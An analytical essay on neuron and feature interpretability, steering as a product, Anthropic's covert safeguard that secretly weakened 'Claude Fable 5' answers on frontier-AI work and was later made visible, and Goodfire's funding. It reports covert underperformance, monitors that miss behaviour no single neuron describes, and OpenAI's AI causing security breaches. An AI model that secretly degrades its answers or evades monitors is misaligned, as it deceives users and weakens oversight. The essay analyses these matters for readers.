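Cammarata's argument starts with a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He and other researchers had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, since it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model that responded to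 "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Another seemed to mix words containing "pr" with random-looking web addresses and some Bengali, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there too.

Each example is persuasive, but someone who looks long enough for a common theme in a set of passages will often find one, and "pointed things" is a broad category. Neel Nanda raises a version of this objection when he complains that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A good test would be to have someone predict, from the description alone, which new passages will activate the neuron and what will happen if it is turned up.

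Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports results for the much older GPT-2 XL. Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, when he was at OpenAI. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading the essay's numbers as a direct improvement from 1.7% to 90%. The two percentages come from different models, and the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have also changed.

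Nanda has another reservation, which matters more to a customer. Understanding part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help plan a takeover of the world when it fires together with one for socks. A monitor built from descriptions of neurons or SAE features could miss behaviour that no single description mentions.

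Reactions outside the field were more excited. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the day of publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he wrote that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply.

If Cammarata is mostly right, a company that sells SAEs loses part of its advantage, because each new model needs a new SAE but already comes with neurons. Someone would still have to describe millions of neurons, but any competent team with access to the weights could do that, and Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that the team could steer with them too. Goodfire is better prepared for a move to neurons than it was in 2024, because an agent that runs experiments can examine neurons as easily as features.

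However, readable neurons wouldn't necessarily give a business the controls it wants. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness someone feels when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. A control a business wants, such as "formal tone" or "less flattery", might involve hundreds of neurons this specific, and somebody would have to work out which ones to change and by how much. Cammarata similarly considers "deception" a useful starting label for what is probably a collection of smaller mechanisms. He thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network first and then measure the part that matters. That would be a much larger project than what Goodfire's monitoring customers are paying for now, which is fitting one probe to one behaviour.

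## Hidden steering in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on general sale. In the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model, Anthropic said that Fable would give weaker help with one kind of work without telling the user, and listed steering vectors among the methods. Ember's customers had chosen for themselves what to change and by how much, but with Fable Anthropic made that choice for its own purposes, and paying customers couldn't see it.

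Researchers and developers were furious, and Anthropic dropped the hidden version the next day.

### A fourth kind of safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. To sell the model to everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers that look for risky requests. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

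Anthropic treated requests aimed at developing frontier language models differently. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines or systems for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. According to the original passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (training only a small number of parameters, as LoRA does). A business deciding how to change a chatbot's tone would compare the same three methods.

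Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect companies that ignored the ban.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. If they used it ten times as much as average, the share would be about 3%. Anthropic didn't say how many of the flagged requests it expected to be harmless.

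The disclosure was easy to miss. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, which named the three visible categories and promised to tell users whenever a fallback happened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that the fourth category was on page 13 of the system card.

### How little is known about the steering

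Anthropic introduced its list of methods with "such as", so the list may have been incomplete. It also joined the methods with "or", without specifying which it applied to any given request. Nobody outside the company knows whether it steered any flagged requests or, if it did, what share.

The source of the vectors is also unknown. Anthropic had plenty of experience with SAEs and could have taken the vectors from SAE features, but it could equally have computed them from contrasting example texts. The case is therefore evidence about steering in general, and only possibly about the feature steering that Goodfire sold.

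Anthropic also didn't publish a test of how well the safeguard worked. It expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one, according to the passage Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It gave no scores for Fable on frontier development with and without the safeguard, and didn't say whether a weakened answer would be vaguer, less thorough or wrong.

The system card contains one clue, in a section on the model's welfare. Anthropic describes the first version of the safeguard there as "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities, and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic treated these failures as possible signs of distress and monitored them with probes and other measures. The model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without it.

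One would expect steering that is too strong to cause reasoning failures. A badly chosen prompt or poor fine-tuning might also cause them, and Anthropic didn't say which method the prototypes used. The result for the launched version is reassuring about distress, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning on other subjects was undamaged.

### The complaints

On the day of the launch, Ready (2026) described the problem from a customer's point of view in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. He runs a small travel app and had trained two of its AI components, one for comparing items and one for ranking results. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about them, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had applied.

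Ready's components were probably far from what Anthropic meant by frontier development. But he had no way to check, so the safeguard made him doubt answers it may never have affected.

Others were angrier, including Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects. He called the policy "appalling" and argued that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is misaligned by definition. Anthropic's system card assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, yet Anthropic designed the hidden safeguard to make Claude less useful for some of that research.

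*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports further reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the restriction would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

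Some well-known users were less troubled. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School praised Fable's performance and didn't dwell on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release exciting but found the safeguards a little "trigger-happy".

Mowshowitz gave the fullest defence, though he also thought the concealment was a serious mistake. He thought Anthropic could legitimately stop rivals from using its best model to build their own. He pointed out that AI companies already suppress some kinds of answer through training, usually without telling anyone when it happens.

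That comparison is imperfect. Training changes the model for everyone, so outside testers can measure the result. A safeguard that applies only to certain requests could lower Fable's score on a test of AI research without the testers knowing, and Understanding AI reports that critics were worried about this kind of benchmarking.

### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told Wired, in a statement that Willison quoted. Anthropic also amended its system card, with the change dated 11 June in the changelog. It replaced the description of the hidden safeguard and kept only the discussion of the safeguard's effects on the model's welfare.

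| | Original safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, made less effective | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; on the API, nobody unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | A notice in the apps; a reason for the refusal on the API |
| Harmless requests flagged | Very few, according to Anthropic | More, at least at first |

Anthropic also said that hiding the safeguard let the company release it sooner. People can probe a visible filter to learn what it catches, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, with few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned users to expect more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

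Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but thought Anthropic had measured the wrong harm. He argued that leaving people to wonder on 3% of requests whether Claude has deliberately given them a worse answer is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. His percentages are only illustrative, but Ready's post supports the argument. Anthropic had estimated how many requests it would weaken, and the greater harm came from people suspecting that theirs were among them.

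The restriction itself remained. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, a spokesperson also gave national security as a reason, saying, for example, that Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

That left some critics only partly satisfied. Willison welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. In a note added to his post, Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said it hadn't fully repaired the broken trust. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had done the right thing once it understood how much people cared.

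### When worse answers are the goal

Steering tends to lower the quality of a model's output. In almost every other use this is a defect, as it was with Auto Steer, but Anthropic wanted Fable to become worse at one kind of work, so the loss of quality was close to the intended effect.

A vendor in this position also avoids several problems that Goodfire's customers had. It already has access to the activations. It doesn't need a searchable catalogue of millions of features, because it needs just a few directions for one purpose and can test them privately for as long as it likes. Users can't read a steering vector as they might read a leaked system prompt, and judging by Golden Gate Claude, the model may not describe the change correctly when asked about it.

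Steering would still have to worsen only the targeted answers. A flagged conversation may include ordinary programming or a question about dinner, and Anthropic had promised that Claude would still respond helpfully. The loss of quality also had to be subtle, because gibberish would reveal the safeguard at once. Users would struggle to notice fluent factual errors like those in Goodfire's pirate test, but the vendor would struggle to confine such errors to one subject.

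If Anthropic steered live requests, it steered some and not others at the scale of a major commercial model, which would be a technical advance on Golden Gate Claude's single setting. Anthropic hasn't said that it did this, and modifying prompts selectively would have been much easier.

Steering was also easy to replace. Within days Anthropic was sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a model it already had. The resulting drop in quality is roughly known. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests programming on real software projects, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable and 69.2% for Opus. Customers can use such figures to decide whether Opus is good enough or whether to take their work elsewhere.

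Anthropic could also have switched models secretly, and it never explained why it chose to modify Fable instead. The price may have mattered to customers, since Fable costs twice as much as Opus. The passage in the original card didn't mention a discount for weakened answers.

### Steering by the vendor and by the customer

Customers who steer a model themselves, as users of Ember and the few testers of Anthropic's Beta Steering API could, choose the behaviour and can compare the answers with and without the change. They can also turn the steering off if it makes the model worse. A vendor may steer the model with the same mathematical operation, but it may want something its customers don't, and if it also hides the change, they can't compare the answers.

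The protests in June were about Anthropic's decisions. People objected to its concealment, and some also objected to any restriction on AI research, even an open one. Both complaints would have been just as strong if Anthropic had used only secret prompts. Interconnects objected to changing the model itself without notice, but made the same objection to changing the data presented to it. It also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, which is essentially what Anthropic did next.

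Some press coverage didn't mention steering. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gave a similar account. Both were wrong, since the original card said Fable would not fall back to a different model. The story was just as damaging to Anthropic despite the error.

So the backlash is poor evidence that customers would reject steering they controlled themselves, and no evidence that they want it. A support desk that reduces flattery in its own chatbot is in a very different position from a researcher who suspects that someone else has reduced the quality of the answers.

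According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos*, Mythos 5 expressed concern in Anthropic's automated welfare interviews about feature steering for purposes other than safety and research. This objection could apply to both kinds of steering, since those purposes would presumably include adjusting a chatbot's tone for a business. Such answers depend heavily on how and where someone asks the question, and Mythos 5 repeatedly told Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. Still, Anthropic says it takes the model's concerns about the safeguards seriously, so the objection might give it one more reason not to revive a steering API.

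Lambert concluded instead that people need open models they can trust, modify and control. Anyone who runs such a model can steer it, though he didn't give that as a reason.

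## What investors paid for

Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. Almost three quarters of the money came in the last round, which the company announced the same month it deprecated its steering interface and API. By then Goodfire was telling investors that it would extract scientific discoveries from models and change how companies train them.

### The three rounds

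| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Goodfire's steering API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not disclosed | Not yet launched |
| 17 April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million | On sale for almost four months |
| 5 February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | Marked as deprecated that month |

The $200 million figure comes from Contrary Research, while Goodfire announced the latest valuation itself.

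Investors in a funding round buy newly issued shares, and the valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, as announced valuations usually do, the investors paid $150 million for about 12% of Goodfire. An investor could pay the February price while thinking the company would probably become worthless. For example, someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $20 billion, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, would calculate an average value of $2 billion.

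Goodfire didn't disclose its revenue or number of paying customers in any of the three announcements. The only revenue figure from an investor appears in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), which notes that Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had built his previous startup to more than $10 million in annual revenue.

Goodfire doesn't appear to have raised a later round. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026 about OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, still used the February valuation.

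### From brain surgery to model design

Myra Deng wrote Goodfire's first funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). She promised developers "precise controls to steer model output" and compared using them to brain surgery. She said this could reduce the need for expensive retraining and for trial and error with prompts, though she later said on a podcast that steering had fallen short of prompting. Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed, which had just invested, predicted that Goodfire's tools would be "a fundamental primitive in AI development", meaning a basic part that other software builds on. The public couldn't try steering with Goodfire's software until six weeks after the announcement.

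By April 2025 Goodfire was selling a steering API but already making a broader pitch. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presents Ember as a "universal, model-agnostic platform" for discovering what a model knows, shaping its behaviour and improving its performance. Steering was still the easiest part to explain. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks for puns in every answer. Ember then finds and changes the right parts of the model, which is essentially what Auto Steer did.

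Between the second and third rounds, Ho discussed Goodfire's plans in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. He compared an ordinary model to a tree that grows wild and said Goodfire wanted to grow something more like a bonsai, shaping the model throughout its training. When Roelof Botha, one of the hosts, asked whether Goodfire would edit finished models or shape them during training, Ho said it would do both. He added that it remained to be seen whether changing the weights directly or some other method would work best, so Goodfire was open about not knowing what form its main product would take.

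Goodfire's February 2026 announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a "model design environment" with two main uses. One is designing models deliberately, through better training and monitors that run alongside the finished model. The other is scientific discovery, by working out what specialised models have learned about subjects such as biology. The announcement doesn't mention Ember or sparse autoencoders. Anyone with an account could use Ember, but Goodfire now wanted to work closely with a few selected partners.

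In the press release, reprinted in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), Goodfire bets that its training methods will let people dictate how a model behaves "without off-target effects". Steering was once supposed to offer the same precision.

Investors' descriptions of Goodfire changed more slowly than its product. On the day of the third round, Sourcery published an interview with Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who had led the second round and joined Goodfire's board. *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures* reports that Goodfire was his biggest bet and describes its product as "brain surgery for AI models". Deng had used the same comparison 18 months earlier for a tool that Goodfire was now retiring, so the phrase does little to show which product an investor has in mind.

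### Was it a bet on steering?

Investors in the first two rounds probably invested partly because they believed in steering. Das wrote that the founders, when Menlo first met them, were asking why models behave as they do and whether anyone could steer that behaviour. However, those rounds raised only $57 million, 28% of the total, and the seed investors had to decide before the product had any customers.

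Ember's prices make it unlikely that steering alone could justify even the second round's valuation. At a generous 25 times yearly revenue, the second round's $200 million valuation would require $8 million a year in revenue, and the third round's $1.25 billion would require $50 million. About 20 customers, each at Ember's usage limit, would have brought in $1 million a year, so the second round would have required about 160 such customers and the third about 1,000.

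Large customers may have had higher limits, and investors in young companies pay for expected growth. But most of Ember's known users were researchers, so anyone who expected $50 million a year must have expected Goodfire to sell something other than Ember or to charge much more for it. At the prices Goodfire later set, it could reach $50 million with about 4,200 Silico users or 50 projects at $1 million each.

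The timing of the third round, which coincided with the retirement of the Ember API, is also evidence that investors weren't paying mainly for steering. Investors usually negotiate for weeks before an announcement. The lead investor, B Capital, had already taken part in the second round, so it was well placed to find out how Ember was doing, and it led the third at about six times the previous valuation. The dates don't show that Goodfire retired the API because of the funding, or that investors asked it to. But unless Goodfire withheld information about Ember from investors, they can't have been paying mainly for future sales of the API.

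### A team that is hard to assemble

Investors were more specific about Goodfire's people than about its customers. Menlo Ventures called them "the best team to solve this problem" and listed their credentials. Besides McGrath, the team included Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo Research and was among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic.

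Personal history also mattered to Work-Bench, which invested in the first two rounds and said its investment was "rooted in community & long-term conviction". The firm had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, and one of its staff had sketched out ideas with him on a whiteboard in Goodfire's earliest days. Work-Bench might well have backed Ho whatever he decided to sell first.

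This explanation fits the seed round best, because investors had little else to judge. It also helps explain why the first product's failure did so little damage, since the researchers could move to another. Goodfire encouraged this view in the February press release, where it described itself as one of the "neolabs", companies that put research first and pursue ideas about training that the largest AI developers have neglected.

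Investors own shares in a company, but its researchers are free to leave. Contrary Research listed this among Goodfire's risks, noting that large technology companies often hire away a startup's staff, sometimes through unusual deals that stop short of buying the company. A talented team makes money for shareholders only if it builds something that sells or a larger company buys the whole business.

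### Training, monitoring and biology

The best-supported explanation for the third round is that investors were betting on uses other than steering. Yanda Erlich of B Capital had previously been an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking how models train. He said that while there he had watched thousands of teams monitor their models without understanding why the models behaved as they did. Those teams build models themselves and are a different group of buyers from Ember's. Goodfire launched Silico for such customers two months after the round. Erlich has an interest in praising a company his firm owns part of, but his reason is at least specific.

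Goodfire also had new results. Eight days before the announcement, it had published a study of Prima Mente's epigenetic model, which learns from chemical marks on DNA. By working out what the model had learned, the researchers identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for Alzheimer's. Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. It also pointed to its work on reducing hallucinations through training.

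These were research results, and Goodfire didn't explain how it would earn money from a biomarker. It named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners without saying what any of them paid. Biology had already featured in the second announcement, in which Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, credited Goodfire's tools with finding new biological concepts in his institute's DNA model. In 2026, such work became one of the company's two main purposes.

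Neither Silico nor the Baseten monitor was out yet in February, so investors also had to agree on a price without knowing whether the replacements would sell.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire soon gave that forecast some support. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were then trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to IT之家, which summarised the report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other arrangement. The two companies never agreed on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and served several AI developers.

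Months after Goodfire had deprecated the steering API, the suggested price was more than four times the February valuation. Nobody paid that price, so it isn't a new valuation, and OpenAI had an unusually urgent problem that summer. Still, OpenAI's interest shows that a large developer wanted help understanding what its models had done. OpenAI had its models' weights and could have steered them without Goodfire's API.

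The talks also support the explanation about scarce researchers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If he was drawn to Cammarata's argument that neurons are already mostly readable, he was interested in research that would make Ember's features less valuable. The agreement that OpenAI and Goodfire eventually signed covers both researchers and software, so it doesn't show which OpenAI valued more.

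### Anthropic's stake

Anthropic's investment in the second round was an impressive endorsement of Goodfire, but it was small. IT之家, again citing The Information, puts it at $1 million, which is 2% of the round and, at a valuation of $200 million, about 0.5% of the company. Menlo described it as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a safety reason. He said people's understanding of AI has to keep up as it becomes more capable, and he called mechanistic interpretability, Goodfire's field, "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. "Steerable" described what he hoped the whole field would achieve, and he didn't say he expected businesses to buy feature steering.

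The size of the stake makes his explanation fairly believable. Half a percent of a startup gives Anthropic little control, and even if the stake grew a hundredfold, the profit would be small for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic may also have wanted to stay close to researchers it might later work with or hire, but there is no direct evidence of that. Its own tests of steering, published six months earlier, had given mixed results, so it had little reason to expect steering to succeed soon as a product.

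Anthropic and Menlo also run the $100 million Anthology Fund together, and Goodfire was one of its first investments, at the seed stage. According to Sourcery, Menlo's partners work closely with Anthropic's president and chief product officer to support the fund's startups. So Menlo's decision to lead Goodfire's next round and Anthropic's decision to join it shouldn't count as independent judgements about the company. Goodfire didn't name Anthropic among the investors in the third round, although its list ended with "and others".

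There is little sign that Anthropic's stake in Goodfire biased its evidence on steering in the company's favour. Anthropic published its mixed results before it invested, and its researchers' later work on steering with plain neurons did not help Goodfire's original business.

Safety was one of the founders' motives. In December 2023, before starting Goodfire, Ho argued in an online essay that companies working on AI safety could grow much faster than charities and raise money from different sources. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose besides profit. When the third round was announced, Ho told Bloomberg that the way the industry develops AI is "quite reckless", according to PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*.

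It is harder to tell how much this moved the investors, because they also used safety as a commercial argument. Das asked whether anyone would be comfortable on a plane whose autopilot nobody understood. He predicted that people would not let black boxes govern their lives, which would give companies a reason to pay for explanations. But Goodfire complained in its own February announcement that the world has never deployed such a transformative technology so quickly with so little understanding of it, which suggests that many customers are willing to buy without an explanation.

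### What other startups raised

If investors mainly wanted steering, the companies closest to it should have raised a lot of money. The known rounds are small.

| Company | What it offered | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Wisent | An API for changing behaviour through a model's activations | £250,000 to £500,000 |
| Tilde Research | Sieve, then tools for training and studying models | $8 million |
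| Guide Labs | A language model with steerable concepts built in | $9.3 million |
| Goodfire | Steering, then a wider platform | $207 million |

The first two amounts come from Contrary Research and date from August 2025, so either company may have raised more since. Guide Labs announced its own figure. Wisent, founded in 2025, raised the least and comes closest to selling only steering. It builds its controls from small sets of contrasting examples instead of training sparse autoencoders.

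The difference is smaller in early funding. Goodfire raised $7 million when its pitch was mostly about steering and editing models, slightly less than Tilde or Guide Labs raised. Its large rounds came after it had broadened that pitch. That fits the idea that investors will fund a small experiment in steering but want a broader plan before they invest more. Goodfire may also have raised more because its researchers were better known or because the company was older by then.

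Investors have put far more into startups that monitor AI agents, such as Braintrust and LangChain. Most of that money went to tools that don't read activations, so Goodfire still has to convince customers that reading them is worth paying extra for.
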